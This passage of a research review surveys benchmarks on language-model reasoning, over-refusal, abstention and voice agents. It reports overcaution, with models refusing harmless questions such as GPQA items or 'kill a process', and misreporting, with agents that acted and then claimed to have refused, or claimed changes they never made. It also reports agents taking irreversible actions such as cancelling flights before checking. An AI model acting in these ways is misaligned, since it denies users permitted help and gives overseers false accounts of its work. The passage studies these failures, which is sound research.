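where $d$ is the distance and $\delta$ is between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The two curves had a correlation of at least 0.80 in every model, and the same was true for trips to buy petrol and to replace a flat tyre. In six of the seven models, the preference for walking was strong enough at short distances to outweigh $\delta$.

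GPT-OSS-120B was the exception. It favoured driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question, but mainly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. A broader test of 500 prompts supports this reading. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote full answers to questions in which something has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash, it was right only 31.7% of the time, the second-lowest result of 14 models.

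Six models favoured the wrong answer at short distances, which is clearer evidence that they missed the point than the similar curves are. The curves alone don't show this, because someone who knows that the car must be there might still feel surer about driving ten kilometres than ten metres. The scores come from the first word of the answer, before the model has written any reasoning, so they measure its initial inclination rather than what it would conclude after working through the problem.

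### Asking both versions of the question

A model that always recommends driving gets the car-wash question right without understanding it. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, for example, a couch becomes a lamp, which a person can carry. If $p_A$ is the probability that a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is the same probability when it has been removed, the model's selectivity is

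$$S=p_A-p_R.$$

Human raters checked every pair, and ten models then answered each question seven times with their default reasoning settings. A model that always chooses the cautious option has $p_A=1$ and $p_R=1$, so its selectivity is zero. The last column of the table covers only the 16 scenarios in which something has to be at the destination.

| | Cautious option, requirement applies | Cautious option, requirement removed | Selectivity | Right when something must be there |
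|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | not given |

All ten models wrongly applied a requirement more often than they missed one. Ordinary tests can't detect the first error because they include only questions where the requirement applies. Claude Opus 4.6 would come first on such a test with a perfect score, but it came fourth in selectivity. The human result is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which questions to keep.

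The car-wash error remained common in some models. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted, the ten models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. The viral question may have entered some models' training data and improved their scores. If so, a question about going to the car wash for a gift card, where walking is fine, has become misleadingly familiar to those models.

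Graders can make the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 the hidden requirement and had it grade answers. When the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it wasn't told the requirement, all its grades were correct.

### Prompts that make the model state the goal

An interview-coaching program happened to answer the car-wash question correctly. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested which part of the program's prompt was responsible. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 100-metre question 20 times under each of six conditions.

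| Added to the question | Right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 6 |
| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and the facts | 19 |
| Role, STAR, the facts and further background | 20 |

STAR (situation, task, action, result) is a framework that job applicants use to organise their answers. Asking the model to use it helped more than telling the model where the car was. The task step seems to matter most. When the prompt included both the role and STAR, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, but focused on getting the person there in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get there, the rest of its answer builds on that sentence.

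The difference between 6 and 17 right answers is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the differences between 17, 19 and 20 could be. With 17 successes in 20 trials, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 62% to 97%, so the experiment doesn't support Jo's conclusion that the facts added 10 percentage points and the background another 5.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up, found that the benefit could disappear in a longer prompt. With the short STAR prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials of a repeat test. With the same four steps inside the coaching program's current prompt of more than 60 lines, it answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The long prompt also included instructions to lead with specifics and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words. One response opened with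 "Short answer: Walk", then went through the four steps and concluded that the user had to drive.

A voice agent would have spoken the wrong answer before correcting itself. Developers often want such agents to give the answer first and keep it short, which leaves no room for the step that helped. But the experiment doesn't show that answering first caused the errors. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, and Jo didn't test the same prompt without the instructions that put the answer first. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so the newer model might have scored 100% without it.

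Li and colleagues tried three prompts on their paired questions with four models. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations, only breaking down the goal with DeepSeek R1 gave a statistically reliable improvement, raising selectivity by 0.04. Listing conditions slightly lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity, because the model more often applied requirements that weren't there. On the team's earlier set of 500 questions, which are not closely matched pairs, listing conditions had seemed to help GPT-5.4, raising the share it got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%.

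Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that a much stricter prompt modestly improved accuracy on altered puzzles. Its instructions were to read the problem twice, not to use memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations, and to do a final check against the question. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points in five small open models, but the best of them still got only 56.4% right.

Prompts that produce larger gains may also make models reject feasible tasks. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested models on requests where an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, was hidden among numbers and other details. When they prompted two models to check first whether the task was feasible, both rejected many more of these requests. But every request in the benchmark was impossible, so the results don't show whether the prompt also made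 the models reject feasible ones.

### Whether the errors prove that models can't reason

Malek and colleagues take their results as a sign that language models imitate their training data instead of truly reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that the models don't check whether a question's content calls for a trick. They consider the objection that it is rational to expect a trick in anything that looks like a riddle, but reply that this doesn't change their conclusion.

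The altered words clearly affected the answers, though in most models not often enough, so the errors don't show that models ignore those words. A model that ignored them would look for a trick equally often in both versions of a riddle. On average, the nine models looked for one in 82.7% of their answers to the originals and 49.7% of their answers to the altered riddles. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from about 98% to 3%.

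Models that answer wrongly also often have the knowledge they needed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recommended walking, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Without any added prompt, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. The question is a strong hint, but the model still had to work out that the car must be at the car wash. Wu and colleagues make a similar argument from cases in which a model noticed that a request was impossible but carried it out anyway. When asked about the same facts without the original task, four models gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. This high rate is less surprising because Wu and colleagues had chosen cases in which the model had already noticed the problem.

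People missed about half of the original riddles, often by reading them too literally, so comparable errors by a model don't show that it can't reason. They suggest that a model's ability to answer a well-known question is weak evidence of how it will handle a variant.

Correct answers don't prove reasoning either. GPT-OSS-120B would have passed the car-wash test because of its weak preference for walking, and o1 answered the chameleon question correctly with an invalid argument. Paired questions are better evidence because a model has to change its answer when the facts change, but they still measure only behaviour, not how the model arrived at it.

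### Models that reason before answering

Fascendini and colleagues tested models without extended reasoning, so their results may not apply to agents that use it. They mention switching it off only for Qwen3.5 and otherwise report default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned by default, that could explain part of its lead. In other tests, reasoning usually helped but didn't eliminate the errors. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used the 149 altered puzzles to compare three models that reason at length with three that don't.

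| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning | Solved only without | Solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o3) | 29.5% | 59.7% | 3 | 48 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro) | 48.3% | 58.4% | 18 | 33 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Sonnet 4) | 46.3% | 54.4% | 25 | 37 |

These comparisons also involve different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole improvement. In the Anthropic pair, the newer model failed on 25 puzzles that the older one solved. Malek and colleagues tested a closer pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of it trained to reason. The reasoning version scored 36% on the trivialised puzzles, against 53% for the ordinary version, although the two were almost equal on the originals. In Nezhurina and colleagues' test, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 did clearly better than ordinary ones on the question about Alice's brother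 and similar problems, but their accuracy still varied greatly with the numbers in the problems.

More recent models do better on car-wash questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity of 0.88 is close to the human raters' 0.87, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed that something had to be at the destination. These figures are from July 2026, and none of the studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, so the remaining errors may already be rarer. Li and colleagues left each model on its default reasoning settings, which may differ between developers, so GPT-5.4's low score might improve with longer reasoning.

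The newest models tested on such questions still fail some of them. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected only 54.8% of Wu and colleagues' impossible requests, and GPT-5.5 rejected 45.5%. Those rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that another strong model got wrong. The over-cautious error is better documented, and it affected even the best models on ordinary questions. In 19 of Li and colleagues' 100 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions, and it never made the opposite mistake.

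## Nonsense questions that get answered and harmless ones that get refused

Unlike the altered riddles, some questions have no right answer, but a language model may answer them anyway because they are worded like ordinary ones. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes, but also answered that the sun has one.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* replied with a prompt that told the model to answer "yo be real" to nonsense. This let GPT-3 reject questions, but it also rejected some sensible ones. In an example from *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, it dismissed a question about the size of the house where Lysander Spooner, a 19th-century American writer, grew up. The question is obscure, but it has an answer. In 2022, Davis tried a prompt with a third option, "I don't know", and found that GPT-3 sorted questions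 better than chance but not reliably.

GPT-3 seems to have judged these questions by how familiar they sounded, which led to two opposite errors. Later models make both errors, answering nonsense that sounds professional and refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Nonsense in professional language

BullshitBench tests the first error with questions that use real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Peter Gostev of Arena, a platform where people compare language models, created it in 2026. The second version has 100 questions, with 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong.

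Three language models grade each response. A clear rejection of the premise scores 2, a response that raises doubts but still goes along with the premise scores 1, and one that treats the question as valid scores 0. The final score is the mean of the three grades.

Gostev (2026), in *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, gives an example about how often a team releases software. After controlling for the age of the code repository and the average file size, how much of the variation is due to indentation style, and how much to the length of variable names? The possible responses differ as follows:

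- Claude Sonnet replied, "You can't meaningfully measure this." That is a clear rejection.
- Gemini said that the question strictly made no sense, but then called both measures strong proxies for a team's engineering culture. Under the definitions, that is a partial challenge.
- A model that announced, say, that indentation explains 12% of the variation and variable names 7% would have accepted the nonsense. (This response is invented.)

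The example also shows how hard it is to write pure nonsense. Indentation style depends partly on the programming language, and teams that use different languages may well release software at different rates. Indentation style could therefore correlate with release rate, although that wouldn't mean that indentation affects releases. This makes Gemini's second sentence misleading rather than absurd.

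Arena tested 88 configurations, meaning combinations of a model and a reasoning setting. The share of clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

By May 2026 the project's page, *BullshitBench v2*, listed 156 configurations. The latest addition was the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. GPT-5.4's best result included more clear rejections.

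Arena concludes that developers can train models to reject nonsense, and that this ability is not a by-product of size or reasoning. The best evidence is the rise from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Sonnet 4.6. Arena reports that larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13%, and Gostev calls the evidence on size inconclusive.

Every question in the benchmark is nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The results don't show how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reject an odd but sensible question, as GPT-3 rejected the one about Spooner's house.

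### Why more reasoning can mean fewer rejections

More reasoning lowered the average BullshitBench scores of several model families. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, an independent reanalysis of 8,000 responses, compared 25 models at different reasoning levels. With more reasoning, 11 scored lower, 8 scored higher and 6 hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the mean score fell by 0.273 for Moonshot's models, 0.098 for Google's and 0.088 for OpenAI's, and rose by 0.043 for Anthropic's.

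Gostev read many of GPT-5.4's reasoning traces. Often one line questioned the premise and the next 20 paragraphs worked on the problem anyway. Gostev suspects that developers trained the models heavily to solve tasks and rarely to decide that a task shouldn't be solved. If so, a longer trace contains more work on the answer, and the doubt gets lost. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models recognised internally that problems had no solution but still didn't decline them.

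The *Methodology Critique* attributes at least part of the effect to the grading. Graders were instructed to judge whether the answer outweighs the objection, which counts against long responses. Reasoning lengthened responses from other companies' models by an average of 155 characters and shortened Claude's by 47. On one legal question, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning opened with a flat denial and scored 2. With reasoning, it called the question "magnificent" and wrote a longer answer based on psychology, which all three graders scored 0.

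Length can't explain most of the differences, though. The correlation between the change in length and the change in score was −0.379, so length accounts for only about 14% of the variation ($0.379^2\approx0.14$). The cause may also run the other way, since answering a nonsensical question naturally takes more words than rejecting it. Gemini's second response would also have misled a user at any length.

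### Three language models as graders

The graders are Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also the top scorer. Its grades for Anthropic's models show no sign of favouritism, as they were 0.045 points lower than those of the other two graders. GPT-5.2, however, graded OpenAI's models 0.261 points higher than the others did. Averaging the three grades reduces such a bias, but it can't remove a preference that all three share, for example for short and blunt responses.

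Arena reports that the graders agree about 80% of the time. The *Methodology Critique* found that they were not unanimous on 30% of responses. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.664, just under the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require even for tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement concerns the middle grade, which Gemini gave to only 5.2% of responses and Claude to 22.3%. This disagreement makes small differences between models unreliable, but not a gap as large as the one between 91% and 48%.

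The grades measure what a model tells the user, so a model can detect a nonsense question and still get the lowest grade. Asked about "fiduciary intensity", Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that this was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system on it. All three graders gave it 0. A user who relies on the answer gains little from a doubt that the model raises and then ignores. A keyword search found similar explicit signs of detection in 194 of the 3,242 responses with the lowest grade, or 6%. Raising all of these to the middle grade would barely affect the comparison, lifting OpenAI's mean score from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364.

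### False premises and missing information

Most unanswerable questions are less strange than these. "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, because she won two, and a good response corrects it. "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" is sensible but leaves out the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses the dog question to show when a model should ask instead of answering.

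Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. It covers false premises, missing context, unclear intentions, matters of opinion, outdated information and questions to which nobody knows the answer. For some of the mathematics and science questions, they kept the original and made a copy without the background information. To give an invented example, "A courier has 12 parcels and delivers 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining.

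No model did well on every set. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers but close to zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, which had the same architecture and first stage of training. Abstention recall fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. The reasoning models often made up information that was missing from the questions. Their reasoning traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, much as GPT-5.4's traces did on BullshitBench. One of the two models, s1.1, answered more questions correctly when it had more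 room to reason, but it abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Tülu 3, an open series of models, helps locate the cause because its developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during the first two stages, in which the model imitates good responses and then learns from preferences. It got worse in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program confirms are correct. That stage gives no reward for an appropriate "I can't tell", and Kalai and colleagues criticise benchmarks for the same incentive. On questions with missing context, however, abstention already fell sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few such questions.

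A prompt that described when not to answer raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without many needless abstentions. But the models are from 2024 and early 2025, and a small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention. This judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models may be due to its errors.

### Agents that should not act

If an agent can use tools, a wrong response may be an action that nobody can undo. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent asked to cancel a user's flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent should check that a suitable seat is available before cancelling. Some agents cancelled first and reported the problem only after they found no suitable seat, when the user no longer had a flight.

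The benchmark consists of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. To pass this second task, the agent must refuse or ask for clarification, and must not have already taken any action the task calls for.

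The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. An agent that acts at random with probability $q$, without reading the task, gets both right with probability

$$q(1-q)\le\tfrac14,$$

so guessing can't score above 25%. The last two rows of the table show agents that always do the same thing.

| Agent | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Both right |
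|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Mean of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |
| Always acts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The two best agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, are tied but make different errors. Gemini acts too readily, while Claude is the only one of the 17 agents that did better at abstaining than at acting. An agent can also fail to act because the task takes several difficult steps, rather than because it is too cautious.

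Skill at one half of the test barely predicts skill at the other. A model that solved the acting version of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other version (a mean correlation of −0.10). Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at abstaining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

Agents abstained correctly in 59.9% of the runs in which they should have. In 19.7% they acted without objecting, and in 17.8% they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. The remaining 2.6% are the most worrying, because the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of failures occurred after a tool had already shown it to the agent. Agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it involved only a report.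 Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

Language models generated the tasks, but three human reviewers each judged 94% to 98% of a sample to be well designed. Each model attempted each task only once.

### Harmless questions with dangerous words

Dialogue agents also make the opposite error of refusing harmless questions. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and words like "kill" and "bomb" are presumably far more common in those requests than in ordinary ones. A model can therefore do well in training by refusing requests that contain such words. It may then refuse to explain how to kill a computer process, which only means stopping a program.

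Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) designed *XSTest* to measure how often models refuse harmless questions. It has 250 harmless questions of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, and violence in video games. Another 200 questions use similar wording but ask for something harmful. With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions. Without that prompt it refused 14%, so the prompt's safety instructions caused many of the refusals. The harmless questions were chosen to provoke refusals, and everyday requests provoke far fewer.

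*OR-Bench* (2024) extended the idea to 80,000 questions and found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Liu and colleagues cite both benchmarks as their reason for testing agents on pairs of tasks.

Needless refusals remain a problem in much stronger models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test, and still got the highest score recorded up to then. The testing company Vals AI let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two models together scored 93.18%. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions.

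On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in counting lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The refusals were therefore concentrated in a few fields, and an average over many fields hides them. They may also have a different cause from those on *XSTest*, because Fable 5's safeguards may respond to a question's subject, such as biology or chemistry, rather than to single words, though either cause can get a student's homework question refused.

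A refusal rate means little without the matching rate for the opposite error. The invented assistants below each answer *XSTest*'s 450 questions.

| Assistant | Harmful questions answered (of 200) | Harmless questions refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 200 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 250 |
| Refuses whenever it sees a dangerous word | 10 | 200 |
| Considers the whole question | 12 | 15 |

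A developer who looked only at the harmful questions would choose the assistant that refuses everything and rate the third slightly above the fourth, while one who looked only at the harmless questions would choose the assistant that answers everything. The same applies to thresholds for unsupported requests.

### Training on matched pairs

The pairs that reveal these errors can also help to correct them. Consider a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word to get the log-odds of refusing. After each training example, the weight of every word in it changes by

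$$\Delta w=\eta\,(y-p),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the classifier should refuse and 0 if it should answer, $p$ is its current probability of refusing, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. All weights start at zero, so $p$ starts at one half.

If the only training question containing "kill" is "How do I kill a person?", the weight of "kill" rises by $\eta/2$ in the first step and continues to rise. Now add "How do I kill a process?" with the label "answer", and update the weights on both questions together. The change for "kill" is

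$$\eta\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\eta\left(0-\tfrac12\right)=0.$$

The same is true of "how", "do", "I" and "a". Only "person" gains weight and only "process" loses it, by equal amounts, so the changes to the shared words continue to cancel in later steps and the classifier has to rely on the word that differs.

But the classifier has learned only that one difference. It would still refuse "How do I kill a person in this video game?", because "person" now triggers the refusal, as "kill" did before. Developers therefore need many kinds of pairs. A language model is far more complicated than this classifier, but training also pushes it to use whatever separates the examples in its training data.

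Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *FalseReject*, a collection of 16,000 harmless questions that sound harmful, with responses that contain explicit reasoning about what would make each question safe or unsafe to answer. Training on these responses substantially reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe overall. Zolkepli's training of Whisper with added spoken phrases is consistent with this result.

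Training a model on the responses of another that rejects nonsense well may not teach it to do the same. According to Anthropic, the developers of DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax trained their models on between 150,000 and more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. The *Methodology Critique* found that these models had a mean BullshitBench score of 0.646, about the same as the 0.656 of models with no known link to Claude. The exchanges probably contained few nonsensical questions, so the models had little chance to learn how Claude rejects them.

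Each nonsense question would need to be matched with a sensible one in the same technical language. The question about indentation and variable names could be paired with one about how much of the variation in releases is due to team size and how much to automated testing. A model trained only on the first question might start to reject the second.

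## Voice agents on noisy calls

The travel agent that cancelled a flight too early received its instructions as text. Over the phone, an agent also has to hear names and numbers correctly, tell which remarks are meant for it, and notice when the caller has finished. Any of these can go wrong on a noisy line, and some can go wrong even without noise.

### The same tasks in text and by phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of an agent's ability carries over from text to speech. Its 278 customer-service tasks, for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, come from an existing text benchmark. After each call, a program compares the company's database with the one correct outcome for that task, so an agent that changes the wrong order fails however well the conversation went.

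GPT-4.1 writes the simulated caller's lines and a synthesiser speaks them. Clean calls use two American voices with no background noise, but still have telephone compression. Realistic calls use five other voices, most with strong foreign accents, and add street noise or a television, gaps in the signal, muffled speech, coughs, interruptions and remarks to someone else.

| System | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
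|---|---|---|
| xAI (Grok Voice Agent) | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI (GPT-Realtime-1.5) | 49% | 35% |
| Google (Gemini Live 2.5) | 31% | 26% |

In text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Ray and colleagues point out that most of the gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents already appears in clean speech. But speech alone doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5 is a different model that can reason for as long as it needs before replying. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length, completed 54% in text, barely more than the best voice agent on clean calls. The pattern also varies by task. In the shop, where agents have to collect many names and addresses, OpenAI's agent completed 71% of tasks on clean calls and 45% on realistic ones, while GPT-5 completed 81% in text. The drop from clean to realistic calls was therefore larger than the gap between text and clean speech.

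### A call that fails at the caller's name

Before the shop's agent can do anything else, it has to find the customer's account, using either an email address or a name and zip code. Ray and colleagues sketch a hypothetical call in which this goes wrong. With invented details, it might go as follows:

1. Marta Nowak, calling from a busy street, gives her name and zip code. The agent hears "Novak".
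2. It searches for Marta Novak, and the database returns no customer.
3. It asks her to spell the surname. She says "N, O, W, A, K", and the agent hears an M at the start.
4. It searches for Marta Mowak and again finds nobody.
5. She says "N, not M". The agent now has to change one letter of the earlier spelling. If it goes back to "Novak" instead, the third search fails too.

The search works only if every character is right. If an agent hears each character correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both a five-letter surname and a five-digit zip code right only 74% of the time. Ray and colleagues found that identification was the main bottleneck in the failed calls they examined. Agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them letter by letter. On realistic calls, some agents stopped responding after several failed searches.

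The one failed call that they publish in full went differently. Google's agent first searched for an email address it had invented, before the caller had given any details. It then found her account and read out her address as 443 Maple Drive. She corrected the number to 445, and the agent updated her profile. She also agreed to exchange a jigsaw puzzle, but the agent never made the exchange. Her "Yes, please" was muffled, so the agent may have missed it. The agent then told her that it had changed the address on an order, although it had not called the tool that does this. Noise is a much less likely explanation for that error. She thanked the agent and ended the call with one of the four required changes made.

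### Checking whether the agent or the caller was at fault

A simulated caller can make mistakes too, for example by giving a detail that isn't in its instructions. To find out how often such mistakes caused a call to fail, two raters examined 91 failed calls and identified the first critical error in each. They agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion.

The calls came from two groups of tasks. In the first group, two text models succeeded but most voice agents failed even with clean speech. In the second, most voice agents succeeded with clean speech but failed with realistic speech.

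| First critical error | Failed with clean speech | Failed only with realistic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned badly or took a wrong step | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Agent went silent or ran out of time | 5 | 5 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |

The agent was therefore at fault in 34 of 43 calls (79%) in one group and 43 of 48 (90%) in the other. These figures support the benchmark, but they don't rule out noise as a cause, because a name the agent misheard over a car horn counts as the agent's error. The breakdown of errors is more informative, because even among tasks that failed only with realistic speech, mishearing was the first error in just a third of the calls. Some of those tasks may be in that group by chance, since an agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time under the same conditions.

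### Separating noise from accents

Ray and colleagues also added one difficulty at a time to the 114 shop tasks. "Turn-taking" here covers interruptions, "mm-hmm", coughs and remarks to other people.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All three | 30% | 45% | 39% |

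Noise alone lowered scores by only 2 to 4 points, which is within the range of ordinary variation. OpenAI's clean score was 71% in this run but averaged 67.5% over two runs, so the second run's score must have been near 64%. Chance probably also explains part of why xAI's agent did better with all three difficulties than with accents alone. The 18-point accent effect for xAI is much harder to explain by chance.

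Noise affects some designs more than others. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested three speech models and seven cascades, which chain a recogniser, a language model and a synthesiser. They repeated 90 simulated calls with a French-accented voice, with coffee-shop noise, and with both. The table gives the average change in the share of tasks completed.

| Condition | Cascades | Speech models |
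|---|---|---|
| French accent | −10 points | no significant change |
| Coffee-shop noise | −10 points | −4 points |
| Both | −19 points | 5 points or less |

A cascade's language model can't check the original audio when a name looks wrong. Cascades that correctly transcribed less than 70% of names, codes and other key details completed 37% of tasks on average, while the others completed 60%. The choice of language model also mattered. Of two cascades that used the Nova-3 recogniser, the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of tasks and the one with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 47%.

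The two studies seem to disagree about accents. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost 11 points with accented callers in *τ-Voice* but showed no significant loss of accuracy in *EVA-Bench*. One reason may be that the accented callers in *τ-Voice* also differ from the clean ones in other ways. The synthesiser instructions for their voices include "distracted", "hurried" and, for one voice, sounding far away. *EVA-Bench* has a smaller version of this problem, because its French-accented calls use a different voice from its clean calls. It also tests only that accent, so it doesn't show how the same models handle a Bengali or Sichuanese speaker.

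### Remarks meant for someone else

When a caller turns away to say "hold on a second" to someone in the room, the agent should carry on or stay silent. Ray and colleagues scored this separately on the realistic calls.

| Correct response | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replied when the caller finished a turn | 81% | 100% | 91% |
| Kept talking through "mm-hmm" | 85% | 2% | 93% |
| Ignored coughs and sneezes | 34% | 5% | 58% |
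| Ignored remarks to someone else | 45% | 10% | 21% |

OpenAI's agent never missed a turn meant for it, but it also reacted to almost every other sound. Google's agent was the best at ignoring remarks addressed to someone else, but it missed about a fifth of the turns meant for it. Wake-word detectors face the same trade-off between missing speech meant for them and reacting to other sounds.

In the published call, the caller said "Give me a moment" to someone else. The agent broke off its question, told her to take her time, and then talked over her answer. That did little harm, but an agent waiting for a yes or no could take a "yes" meant for someone else as permission to place an order.

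These remarks are all in the caller's voice, so an agent couldn't have rejected them by recognising who was speaking. Other people's voices occur only as background noise, so neither test measures how often an agent obeys a bystander. *τ-Voice* also adds the remarks together with interruptions and coughs, so it doesn't show how many tasks fail because of the remarks alone.

### Acting before the caller has finished

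People often change a detail in the middle of a sentence. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how voice agents handle this, using 100 recordings of 12 real speakers, some with Korean or Russian accents. Most of the recordings were made with built-in microphones in quiet or mildly noisy places. The speakers knew what to ask for but chose their own words, so the recordings contain false starts, pauses and self-corrections. To pass, an agent had to call exactly the right tools with the right values.

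| System | All recordings passed | Self-corrections passed | Acted before the speaker finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 17% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 18% |
| Cascade (Whisper and GPT-4o) | 45% | 18% | not given |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 42% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 23% |

In one recording, the speaker asks about flights to Rome on June 1, then changes the request to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 began searching for flights to Rome 2.3 seconds before the speaker had finished, and didn't change the destination after the correction. GPT-Realtime waited until 2.6 seconds after the speaker had finished and searched for flights to Milan on June 3.

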